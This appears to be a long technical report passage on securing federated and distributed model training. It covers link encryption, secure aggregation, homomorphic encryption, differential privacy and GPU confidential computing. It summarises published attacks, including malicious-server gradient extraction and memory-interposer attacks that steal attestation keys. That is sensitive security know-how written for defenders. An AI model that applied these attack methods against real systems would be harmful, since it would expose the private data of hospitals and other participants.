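Cloud providers encrypt some traffic automatically. As of 2025, AWS encrypted traffic between many of its newer machine types in the same region, if the traffic stayed within one private network or two directly linked ones. Google Cloud encrypted traffic between virtual machines when it left sites under Google's physical control. Microsoft encrypted traffic between Azure data centres with MACsec, but customers had to switch on encryption between machines in a virtual network.

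These protections do not necessarily extend to the network between GPUs. Azure's largest GPU machines exchange gradients over InfiniBand, which is separate from the virtual network and so not covered by that encryption option. AWS uses a transport called SRD for fast traffic between machines. Gao and colleagues list no encryption for SRD itself, so any protection has to come from another layer. Customers therefore need to check whether gradients are encrypted on their particular machine type and network.

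NVIDIA now sells hardware, called Scale-In, that is meant to manage encryption across a whole cluster. It launched in August 2026, though NVIDIA's networking chief, Gilad Shainer, presents it mainly as a way to keep AI agents "contained in their sandbox" (Albertson, *AI networking adds security*, November 2026).

The central component is BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor that runs outside the customer's operating system. NVIDIA says it can handle encryption and similar work at up to 800 gigabits per second. That matches the speed of a Vera Rubin server's front-end connection, but the four back-end paths that carry GPU traffic have eight times that capacity combined. ConnectX-9 cards handle those paths, and a system called Astra coordinates encryption and keys across both networks.

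NVIDIA introduced Astra in January 2026 with an emphasis on taking control of the GPU network cards away from tenants. A tenant with administrator rights can use the cards but can't change their settings, which should prevent the kind of tampering that Oracle guards against. Astra also leaves the cloud provider in charge of the encryption. This helps tenants who worry about other tenants, but a tenant who distrusts the provider has to encrypt the data before it reaches the provider's card.

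### Certificates, keys and checkpoints

Someone has to issue every machine an identity and revoke it when necessary. FLARE distributes credentials in startup kits, so anyone who copies a hospital's kit may be able to pose as the hospital. Flower includes a script that generates certificates, but its developers warn against relying on it in production and recommend a different key pair for each service so that one stolen key doesn't compromise them all. In a peer-to-peer system, every machine both accepts and opens connections, so P2PFL gives each node two certificates (*Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*).

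Revoking a certificate is harder than issuing one, because other machines keep accepting it until it expires unless they check a list of revoked certificates. Short lifetimes reduce the problem, but certificates then have to renew automatically, or a run lasting months could stall when a machine tries to reconnect. Revoking a certificate also doesn't close a TLS connection that is already open. Flower avoids this by checking a signature on every request, so a client that the operator removes can't take any further part in the current run. The removal is permanent, and the client needs a new key pair to return. A removed client still has any weights it has already downloaded.

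Sending large model updates can quickly reach the limit on how much data one session key should encrypt. The TLS 1.3 standard recommends changing an AES-GCM key after about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 GB. A client sending 140 GB updates over one connection would reach that limit during the third update. TLS can derive the next key from the current one without interrupting the connection. This derivation can't be reversed, so an attacker who steals the current key can't read traffic encrypted with earlier keys. However, the attacker can derive later keys until the client and server perform a new key exchange.

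Checkpoints need separate protection because link encryption ends at the storage server, so a checkpoint copied between sites over TLS arrives as plaintext unless the file itself was also encrypted. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB under one nonce, so a 140 GB checkpoint has to be split into chunks. The encryption should authenticate each chunk's position and the total number of chunks, or an attacker could swap or remove chunks without any authentication tag failing. The decryption key should travel separately from the file.

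Operators also need to control which programs can open the file once it arrives. NVIDIA's DOCA Vault uses the BlueField card to check file requests and can refuse programs that shouldn't read a model. This could stop an intruder who has taken over the operating system from copying the checkpoint from storage, although the training program still needs to load the weights into memory.

### The receiver still decrypts everything

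Encrypting every link greatly reduces the number of people who can read the traffic. The case for it is very strong when training crosses the public internet or leased lines. It is weaker inside a well-guarded single-tenant cluster, but hardware encryption has made the usual objection about speed less persuasive.

Each encrypted connection still ends at a machine that has the key, such as a neighbour in the ring or a federated server. If a hospital is worried about what the company running the server might do with its patients' data, link encryption doesn't help, because that company is the intended recipient.

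## The case for hiding each update from the server that adds them up

Some researchers think link encryption guards against the wrong party in federated learning. Few outsiders can tap a hospital's connection, but the company running the server can read every client's update in every round. In *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume the links are encrypted and look for leaks on the server and the clients instead.

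The single-layer example showed that a gradient can expose the data used to compute it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google (2017) warned that when a phone keyboard learns from what people type, someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words that user typed.

The server doesn't need to see individual updates, because it computes the new model from their average, which requires only their sum and the number of clients. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum without seeing any single update. Much of the later work builds on the protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al.).

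### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 2, and the server should learn only their sum, 14. The arithmetic is modulo 100, which takes the remainder after dividing by 100, so 116 becomes 16 and −125 becomes 75.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 30, clients 1 and 3 on 81, and clients 2 and 3 on 46. In each pair, the first client adds the mask to its own number and the second subtracts the mask from its own.

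| Client | Holds | Calculation | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 30 + 81 = 116 | 16 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 30 + 46 = 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 − 81 − 46 = −125 | 75 |

The server adds 16, 23 and 75 to get 114, which is 14 modulo 100. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about client 1's 5 from the 16 alone, because a random mask was equally likely to turn any number from 0 to 99 into 16.

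A real update is a long list of fractions, so clients first round each one to a whole number in a fixed range, then add a separate mask to each. The modulus has to exceed the largest possible sum, or the total would wrap around. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit values, the sum can need 26 bits, so each client sends 26 bits per value instead of 16. Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that, with that many clients and about a million values, clients send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. The larger values account for most of the increase.

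### Agreeing on masks and coping with dropouts

Every pair of clients runs a key exchange to agree on a short shared seed, so they don't have to send each other full masks as long as the update. Both clients feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, which always expands the same seed into the same long list of random-looking numbers. Phones usually can't connect to each other directly, so the server relays the key-exchange messages without learning the seeds.

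Phones also lose their connection or run out of battery. If client 3 drops out before sending its number, the server gets 16 + 23 = 39 instead of 12, the sum of clients 1 and 2's actual values, because the masks they share with client 3 are still in the total. The server could ask both clients for those masks, but they might also drop out before answering, and the server would then have to start another round of requests.

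Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with Shamir secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares. Any *t* shares can rebuild the secret, but fewer reveal nothing about it. With *t* = 2, the secret is a straight line's height at x = 0. To share the number 42, a client might pick the line 42 + 17x, working modulo 97. The heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 59, 76 and 93, and each client gets one of them. Two points determine the line and so the 42, but a line through a single point could have any height at x = 0. Larger thresholds use curves instead of lines.

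Before sending its masked update, each client splits the secret key behind its pairwise masks this way. It encrypts each share for its recipient, so the server can deliver the shares without reading them. When client 3 drops out, the server collects enough shares from the other clients to rebuild client 3's key and recompute the two masks. The masks add up to 127, or 27 modulo 100, and subtracting 27 from 39 gives the correct 12.

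### Why each client needs a second mask

Client 3 may only have been slow. If its 75 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server can recover client 3's number by computing 75 + 81 + 46 = 202, which is 2 modulo 100. A dishonest server could cause this by pretending that the client had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second, private mask generated from a seed it chooses alone, and splits that seed into shares too. If client 3's private mask is 60, it sends 35 instead of 75. A server that rebuilds and removes only the pairwise masks gets 62 and can't separate the update from the private mask.

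At the end, the server tells the clients which of them delivered an update and which dropped out. If a client dropped out, the others release their shares of its key. If it delivered an update, they release their shares of its private seed, which lets the server subtract its private mask from the total. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for any one client.

A dishonest server might collect both kinds of share by telling half the clients that client 3 had delivered its update and the other half that it had dropped out. To prevent this, each client signs the list of survivors it received, and releases shares only if at least *t* clients have signed the same list. If *t* is more than half the clients, two conflicting lists can't both get enough signatures unless some clients sign both. The server's accomplices could do that, so the threshold has to be higher if it may have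 any. With 100 clients and a threshold of 67, the protocol tolerates up to 33 accomplices, and the sum still contains at least 34 updates from honest clients.

The server could also create fake clients. If every client but one is fake, the server knows all the masks. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a registry of identities that the server can't add to at will. A group of hospitals could keep such a registry fairly easily. The assumption is less plausible for phones, where the company running the server may also control registration and write the app that does the masking.

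Secure aggregation also doesn't replace link encryption. An eavesdropper who records the masked updates and the released shares could compute the same sum as the server, and the server still has to send the new model back to the clients. Bonawitz and colleagues assume a private, authenticated channel between each client and the server.

### Protocols in which clients send one message

The 2017 protocol slowed down when clients dropped out, because the server had to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining client. In the researchers' test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 values each, the server's computation took about 5 seconds with no dropouts, 3 minutes when 10% of clients dropped out, and nearly 7 minutes when 30% did.

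In *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) had each client share masks with only a limited set of neighbours, so each client's workload grows much more slowly than the number of clients. *LightSecAgg*, by So, He and colleagues (2022), reduces the work caused by dropouts. The server recovers the surviving clients' combined mask in one step instead of rebuilding the missing clients' masks one at a time.

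Clients still had to stay online and wait for each other. If 10 phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and some of the first may have left by then. Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that having to keep phones online for several rounds limited its use.

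*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), presented at CRYPTO 2025, removed the waiting. Each client encrypts its update with its own key, sends one message and leaves. The server can add up the ciphertexts, and the sum of the clients' keys decrypts the result. A committee, which may consist of other clients, helps the server obtain that summed key but not the individual keys. The committee handles only the short keys, so its work doesn't grow with the size of the model. The scheme relies on a majority of the committee refusing to collude with the server.

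A client with 100,000 values uploads less than 500 kilobytes, or less than 5 bytes per value. At that rate, an update for the 70-billion-parameter model would take up to 350 GB instead of 140 GB, while the small adapter pair described earlier would need about 1.3 MB. These protocols therefore suit phones and fine-tuning far better than training a very large model from scratch.

*OPA*, by Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024), also appeared at CRYPTO 2025. Each client sends only one message to the server, but clients must send shares of their keys to the committee themselves. *DisAgg* (2026) argues that OPA's overhead grows with both the model and the committee. According to Flower's *Secure aggregation, one shot*, JPMorgan has contributed a one-shot protocol to the Flower framework, so federated projects can try the approach without writing their own cryptography.

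Work in 2026 has concentrated on the committee. In Willow, somebody has to check that a dishonest server hasn't counted a client twice, and the total effort grows with the number of clients. With *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) replace most of that checking with a proof smaller than 60 kilobytes, which a committee member can verify in under a second even for 8 million clients. They also found a gap in Willow's security proof, because the proofs sent with clients' messages had to meet a stricter condition to prevent an attacker from submitting a ciphertext that might be derived from somebody else's.

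Garg, Kavousi and colleagues (2026) made the committee's traffic independent of both the number of clients and the length of the update in *Lighthouse*. With 1,024 clients, the server sends the committee over 100 times less data than in Flamingo and Willow, and the committee sends back over 300 times less. (Flamingo, from 2023, is an earlier committee-based protocol.)

Google plans to use a one-message protocol in Android's SafetyCore service to collect statistics on how well safety features work across many phones, not to train models. Google did more than any other company to develop secure aggregation, originally for training keyboard models. It now relies on trusted execution environments for that training instead, as *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes.

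### Adding updates while they are encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them. The server only needs to add the updates, so an additively homomorphic scheme is enough. Each client encrypts its update, the server combines the ciphertexts into an encrypted sum, and whoever holds the secret key decrypts the sum.

The Paillier scheme, from 1999, encrypts whole numbers. Its public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and its ciphertexts are numbers below n². With a toy key of n = 15, the clients' values 5, 7 and 2 could become 68, 169 and 58. The server multiplies these modulo 225 and gets 86, which decrypts to the sum, 14. This works because each value is in an exponent in its ciphertext, and multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents. Encryption also mixes in a random number, so the same value gives a different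 ciphertext each time.

In practice, n has about 3,072 bits, and a ciphertext has twice as many. Encrypting one 16-bit value per ciphertext would waste most of that space, so clients pack many values into one large number. If each value gets 26 bits, which leaves room for the sums of 1,024 clients, 118 values fit. Clients first have to turn fractions into whole numbers, for instance by multiplying them by 10,000 and rounding, and the addition is then exact.

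CKKS encodes a whole list of real numbers, often several thousand, as one polynomial. It hides this polynomial by adding another that looks random to anyone without the secret key, plus a small random error. The server adds ciphertexts coefficient by coefficient, which adds the lists entry by entry. The errors also add up, so the clients' total might decrypt to 14.0000002 instead of 14. Training tolerates errors this small, and CKKS suits long lists of fractions better than Paillier does. A large enough quantum computer could break Paillier by factoring n, but no known quantum algorithm efficiently solves the lattice problems on which the security of CKKS rests (a lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions).

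The small error in CKKS decryption can expose the secret key. The server already has the ciphertext of the sum, so if the key holder gives it the exact decrypted result, error included, the server can solve for the key. To prevent this, the key holder has to add fresh noise before releasing the result.

Kun (2026) concedes in *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* that the encryption adds considerable overhead but says this overhead is falling rapidly. Kun writes about running trained models on encrypted inputs, which takes much harder computations than adding updates. Some federated systems save time by encrypting only part of each update.

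### Who holds the decryption key

In the simplest arrangement, all the clients share one secret key that the server never gets, so the server can't read even the sum of their updates. After the first round, it may not know the model it is helping to train. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server learns the sum. *EIFL* (2026) cites several schemes that keep the result encrypted but finds that they require a lot of computation.

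One dishonest client is enough to break this scheme. The server has every hospital's ciphertext and each hospital has the key, so if one hospital gives the server its key, the two can read all the updates. An intruder who steals the key from the least careful hospital can do the same with the server's help. If a separate company holds the key instead, the clients have to trust that company not to cooperate with the server.

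A safer arrangement splits the key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. But a dishonest server might give them a single hospital's ciphertext and call it the sum. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that schemes of this kind need a way to verify the server's additions.

*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) has each client encrypt its update under its own key, using a version of CKKS that can add updates encrypted under different keys, and also applies pairwise masks. The protocol withstands a server that colludes with all but two clients. No protocol that reveals the sum can do better, because if all but one client collude, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the last client's.

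### When the server sends clients different models

Secure aggregation hides the updates, but the server still chooses the model that clients use to compute them. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed how a malicious server can use this control to expose one client, no matter how many take part.

The server sends the real model to its target and a sabotaged one to everyone else. The attack is simplest with ReLU, a common function between layers that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to negative numbers, the layer outputs only zeros, whatever the input. Small changes to those weights don't affect the output, so their gradient is also zero. The other clients honestly compute updates full of zeros, and the sum equals the target's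 update. In the example with three clients, the first two would contribute 0 instead of 5 and 7, so the server would receive client 3's value, 2. If clients send their new weights instead of a gradient, the sabotaged models come back unchanged, and the server subtracts them from the sum.

A client might become suspicious of a model that always outputs the same thing. A second version of the attack is harder to notice because it tampers with only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. In the target's copy of the model, those parameters have a nonzero gradient only if the training data has some property the server is looking for, such as containing a particular person's record. In everyone else's copy, the gradient for those parameters is always zero, so the server can tell from the sum whether the target's data has the property.

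None of this breaks the cryptography. The proofs for secure aggregation assume that the server can't influence clients' inputs, but in federated learning it can. Pasquini and colleagues say existing systems therefore offer a "false sense of security". That is fair if the server is actively malicious, but an honest-but-curious server, or a thief who copies its stored messages, still learns only the sums.

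*Flamingo* (2023) describes a remedy with almost no overhead. Each client computes a hash of the model it received, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and mixes it into the seed for its pairwise masks. Masks between clients that received the same model cancel as before, but if the target's model differs from everyone else's, its masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total. Any system with pairwise masks should probably do this. Protocols without them would need another check, such as having clients compare signed hashes.

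A dishonest server can also lie about keys or who took part. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) requires the server to commit to one list of the clients' public keys, and clients can check their neighbours' keys against that list. It also requires signed acknowledgements later in the round. The protocol still assumes honest registration.

### When everyone gets the same altered model

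Comparing hashes doesn't help if the server sends the same malicious model to everyone. The survey *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska et al., 2024) describes an attack that adds a layer near the start of an image model. The layer measures a property of each image, such as brightness, and each row of its weights responds only to images above that row's threshold. Subtracting one row's gradient from the next leaves only the contribution of images that fall between the two thresholds. If there is just one such image, dividing the result by the matching difference in the bias gradients recovers it, as with the single layer at the start of the report.

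This division works on the sum as well as on a single update, so secure aggregation doesn't stop it. The server doesn't learn which client the image came from, but a medical scan or a photograph of a face may still identify the person it shows.

A careful client could refuse a model with an unexplained extra layer, but it can't easily recognize malicious weights by inspecting them. *ARES* (2026) presents an attack that changes only the weights and still recovers images from large batches. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) uses tampered weights to attack the fine-tuning of language models, and one of its goals is to bypass secure aggregation.

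Clients could instead stop relying on the server for the new model. If each client starts from a model it trusts and applies the published sum itself, the server can't substitute different weights between rounds. Clients then need to verify that the sum is genuine. Many schemes do this with a homomorphic hash, which lets anyone compute the expected hash of the sum from the hashes of the separate updates. According to *EIFL*, most of these schemes require clients to agree on secret information in advance, which is itself a risk. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) adds that checking the server's work is still resource-intensive for models with billions of parameters. Clients must also get their first model from somewhere, and that model may already be malicious.

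### Small groups and repeated rounds

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum can still leak information. With two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum to obtain the other's. With a few more, the sum may still reveal a good deal, and *When the Aggregator Cheats* warns that attackers may be able to reconstruct data from it when organizations train together. Training across phones is usually safer in this respect because thousands can take part in each round.

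Repeated rounds give the server more sums to compare. If clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round and only clients 1 and 2 in the next, the difference between the sums is roughly client 3's update, provided the other two send similar updates both times. Shi and colleagues describe an attack that extends this idea to many clients. The server records the sums from many rounds and uses information about how often each client took part to solve for the separate updates.

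Pasquini and colleagues doubt that this would work in a large deployment. The server has to keep sending the same model, and clients have to train on the same data each time, whereas most phones in a large system take part only once. Hospitals fit these conditions better because there are few of them, they join every round, and their records don't change much between rounds. Requiring a minimum group size and keeping membership fixed from round to round would help. Comparing model hashes would reveal a server that gives clients different models, but not one that resends the same old model to everyone.

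### Adding noise to the sum

Noise can limit what the sum reveals even if the model is malicious or the group is small. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. For any set of possible results, the probability with that person's data must be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and ε = 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

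Clients first scale down any update above a fixed size, which limits how much each can influence the sum. Random noise is then added in proportion to that fixed size. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), in a basic federated system either each device adds an excessive amount of noise or the clients have to trust the server to add it.

Secure aggregation allows a compromise that Google's Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) call distributed differential privacy. Suppose there are 1,000 clients and the sum of their updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. If each client had to protect its own update, it would add noise of 10, and the sum would have noise of about 316, because the standard deviation of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. With secure aggregation, nobody sees the separate updates, so each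 client can add noise of about 0.32, which gives the sum the required 10.

This noise also protects the target in the attack by Pasquini and colleagues, because the other clients still add their noise when their gradients are zero. But if the server controls 999 of the 1,000 clients, those clients can leave out their noise, and the target has only its own noise of 0.32. Shi and colleagues note that attacks of this kind have defeated secure aggregation combined with distributed noise. The noise therefore depends on the same protection against fake clients as the masks do. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* proposes adding a small piece of trusted hardware to the server to produce proofs of what the server did, which some of the clients then audit.

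Noise also makes the model worse. Wei and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, enough noise to stop gradient leakage lowered accuracy by 10% on a set of face photographs and by 30% on CIFAR-100, a standard small-image dataset. Large groups lose less accuracy because the server divides the noise in the sum by the number of clients. An amount of noise that would ruin the average of ten hospitals' updates may hardly affect the average of ten thousand phones' updates. Privacy loss also accumulates over rounds. Under the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at 0.1 give a total of 10, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure. Hospitals that train together for many rounds may not find any setting that gives both a useful model and a convincing privacy guarantee.

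### The new model still goes to every client

None of these methods hides the new weights from the clients, which need them to continue training. So a single dishonest client, or an intruder on its computer, can copy the whole model.

Clients can also learn about each other this way. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) observes that a client can subtract its own contribution from the global model to estimate fairly well what the others contributed. Noise that was already in the sum when the server computed the new model limits what this reveals about any one person. Checking that everyone received the same model doesn't prevent the subtraction, because the client is using the model it was supposed to get.

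Secure aggregation therefore suits people who want to hide their data from the organizer and don't mind sharing the finished model. It does little for a company that mainly wants to protect its weights, because such a company usually owns the data too and has no reason to hide updates from its own server. If it trains on other people's machines, it needs a way to stop those people from reading the weights while the processor is using them.

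## The case for attested hardware at both ends

Supporters of confidential computing want weights and updates to be readable only inside processors that have proved which code they are running. The cloud provider could still switch a machine off, but its administrators couldn't read the machine's memory. A company running a federated server for hospitals couldn't read the updates they send to it. A company training on rented GPUs could also hide its weights from the GPUs' owners, which neither link encryption nor secure aggregation can do.

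When machines pass gradients around a ring, a single unprotected machine would expose gradients from the protected ones. In federated learning, hospitals usually trust their own computers, so attesting the server matters most.

### From start-up to the first gradient

Cloud providers run customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server. The hypervisor, the program that manages these machines, can normally read all their memory. Recent server processors from Intel (with TDX) and AMD (with SEV-SNP) can also run confidential virtual machines, in which the processor encrypts the memory and blocks the hypervisor from reading it.

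*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how a GPU joins the protected area. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode and restarts it, after which it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Once the virtual machine has started, its GPU driver performs a key exchange with the GPU so that the two can encrypt the data they send each other.

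The next step is attestation, in which the main processor signs a report that includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the GPU signs a report on its own hardware and firmware with a private key that is fused into the chip during manufacture and that no software can read. A verifier compares both reports with known good values. Programs can use the GPU only after this check succeeds.

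The virtual machine shouldn't contain any secrets yet. The training company keeps its checkpoint and data encrypted in storage and leaves the keys with a key broker, a service that releases them only under conditions the company has set. If the reports meet those conditions, the broker encrypts the keys so that only this virtual machine can decrypt them. The virtual machine then decrypts the checkpoint in its protected memory.

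The GPU can't read that memory directly. The driver writes encrypted data to a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies the data and decrypts it internally. The hypervisor can also read the bounce buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* describes what happens to the gradients next. GPU 0 encrypts its slice a₀ and sends it to GPU 1, which decrypts it, adds a₁, and encrypts the sum for GPU 2. An eavesdropper who intercepts the messages entering and leaving a GPU can no longer subtract one from the other to get that GPU's gradient. The GPU's memory is considered safe because it is inside the same sealed package as the processor. The repeated encryption is slow. Even after tuning, each training step for one language model took three times as long in an emulation with four GPUs.

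### What a signed report can miss

The hash in the attestation report covers what was in the virtual machine when it started, but operators often load programs later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that two programs on the same machine can then have identical reports, so a broker that relied only on the report might give one program the other's keys. The company, which sells such a system, adds each program's identity to the report. Its broker also refuses the key if someone runs the right program with different settings. This matters in training because the same script with a different output folder could save the weights unencrypted where the operator can read them.

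A report also doesn't show where a machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could exploit this in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a client can verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. In federated learning, a hospital could send its update to a compromised server after verifying a genuine one.

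### Which links NVIDIA encrypts

NVIDIA's recent generations of hardware differ in how far the protected area extends.

| Link | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor to GPU | Encrypted over PCIe | Encrypted over PCIe | Encrypted over NVLink-C2C |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |
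| Between servers or racks | Needs separate encryption | Needs separate encryption | Network cards can encrypt with IPsec or PSP |

NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. All eight GPUs and the switches between them are attested and belong to one customer's virtual machine, so other customers shouldn't be able to reach the traffic. Someone who physically tapped the links might still read gradients.

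Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but software support came later. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA's driver notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) listed Blackwell only for single-GPU use. NVIDIA's later post on hardware-rooted security lists eight-GPU support for two Blackwell systems, HGX B200 and B300. Customers therefore have to check the driver version as well as the chip.

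NVIDIA's Vera Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. *Confidential AI Solutions*, also from NVIDIA, describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Racks built around the previous CPU, Grace, can't offer rack-wide protection because Grace doesn't support confidential computing.

A run the size of Llama 3 405B's, with 16,384 GPUs, would fill 228 of these racks, and its gradients would have to travel between them. The network cards can encrypt that traffic, but with Astra the cloud provider still controls the encryption. NVIDIA says customers can include the cards in attestation, which would show that a card runs genuine firmware but would not rule out someone else having the keys. A customer who distrusts the provider would still have to encrypt the data inside the confidential virtual machine, which puts the work back on the main processor.

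### Adding up updates inside an enclave

An enclave (a trusted execution environment) makes federated aggregation fairly simple. Each hospital checks the server's attestation and encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave decrypts the updates and releases only their sum. The hospitals don't need to mask their updates, and if one drops out, the enclave adds up the updates it received. The enclave can also add all the noise for differential privacy, so fake clients can't weaken the protection by leaving out their share of the noise.

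Google's keyboard models now train this way. In the design that Eichner and colleagues published in 2024, each phone encrypts its upload under a policy that lists which programs may process it. A component called the ledger, which also runs in a trusted execution environment, controls the decryption keys and tracks how the data has been used. A program gets access only if its attestation matches the policy and the policy allows another use, so Google's engineers shouldn't be able to run a newly written program on old uploads.

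Outsiders can verify much of this because the server code is open source. They can read a program to see whether it adds enough noise, then build it and check that its hash matches the one in the policy. With an ordinary server, they would have to trust Google on both points. But they can't tell from the code whether somebody has tampered with the hardware. They also have to trust Google's software on the phone, which checks the policy and encrypts the data.

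If the enclave also computes and signs the new model, clients can reject any model without the enclave's signature, which would stop the server from sending one client a sabotaged version between rounds.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Companies that own valuable models are under pressure to let customers run them on the customers' own machines. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The model's owner sets conditions for the hardware and software, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them.

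*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a key broker checks a program before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The program first requests a single-use challenge from the broker, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The processor then signs a report that ties the challenge to a measurement of the program and to a separate key for receiving the decryption key. The broker releases the decryption key only after checking the signatures and confirming that nobody has revoked the certificates. The owner can withdraw access later, though this presumably does little about a copy that someone has already extracted.

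OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Its public demonstration is much less convincing, because the broker and the program run together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence in place of a real chip's report and a placeholder in place of a real key. The public test suite passes all 91 checks, but it uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The tests therefore show that the code follows its own rules, but not that it can recognize a genuine chip. An owner would have to test that on the machine that will receive the weights.

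A training company could use the same approach for checkpoints it sends to a rented cluster. The manifest controls only who can decrypt the initial weights, so the company would still have to encrypt the gradients and weights that the machines exchange afterwards.

### Reading protected memory with cheap equipment

A server's main memory sits in modules outside the processor, so data moving between them crosses the circuit board. Intel and AMD processors encrypt the data before it leaves the chip. Since 2025, several research teams have defeated that protection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

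| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 (older) | Extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 (current) | Stole Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, September 2026 | $159 | DDR5 (current) | Interfered with protected memory on both makes and forged Intel attestation reports |

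All three attacks require physical access to the server. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires a compromised operating system kernel and takes about three minutes. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) needed control of the host's software and one brief visit to install the DDRop device. Someone working for the cloud provider could conceivably have both physical and software access. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM and DDRop, mentions data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

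*TEE.fail* is probably the most damaging for key release. In it, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, which let them sign false reports for computers with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running GPU programs outside any enclave, by presenting another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. A key broker that accepts any machine with a valid report could give such an attacker the model. Pogorelec notes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, because a valid signature looks the same whether or not the signing key was stolen.

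AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In response to Battering RAM and a similar attack, Intel (2025) recommended a stronger memory-integrity mode on its newer processors and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Even with that mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had started themselves.

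NVIDIA's position is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but also list as a goal that interposers on memory and PCIe connections "cannot leak data or code". TEE.fail used such an interposer, with second-hand equipment and simple soldering. NVIDIA can reasonably say that the weakness is in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption, but its GPUs depend on those companies' processors for attestation, so its customers are still exposed.

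Good physical security at a data centre makes these attacks difficult, as the chip makers argue. But the cloud provider controls that security, and the chip makers market confidential computing as protection from the provider. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the problem will last as long as those processors stay in use.

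### Attacks that need only software

Guards and cameras don't help against an attacker who controls the hypervisor, and confidential virtual machines are supposed to keep that attacker out. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* also targets AMD processors and lets privileged software recover data from confidential virtual machines. AMD has assigned that flaw a vulnerability number but treats the memory attacks as out of scope.

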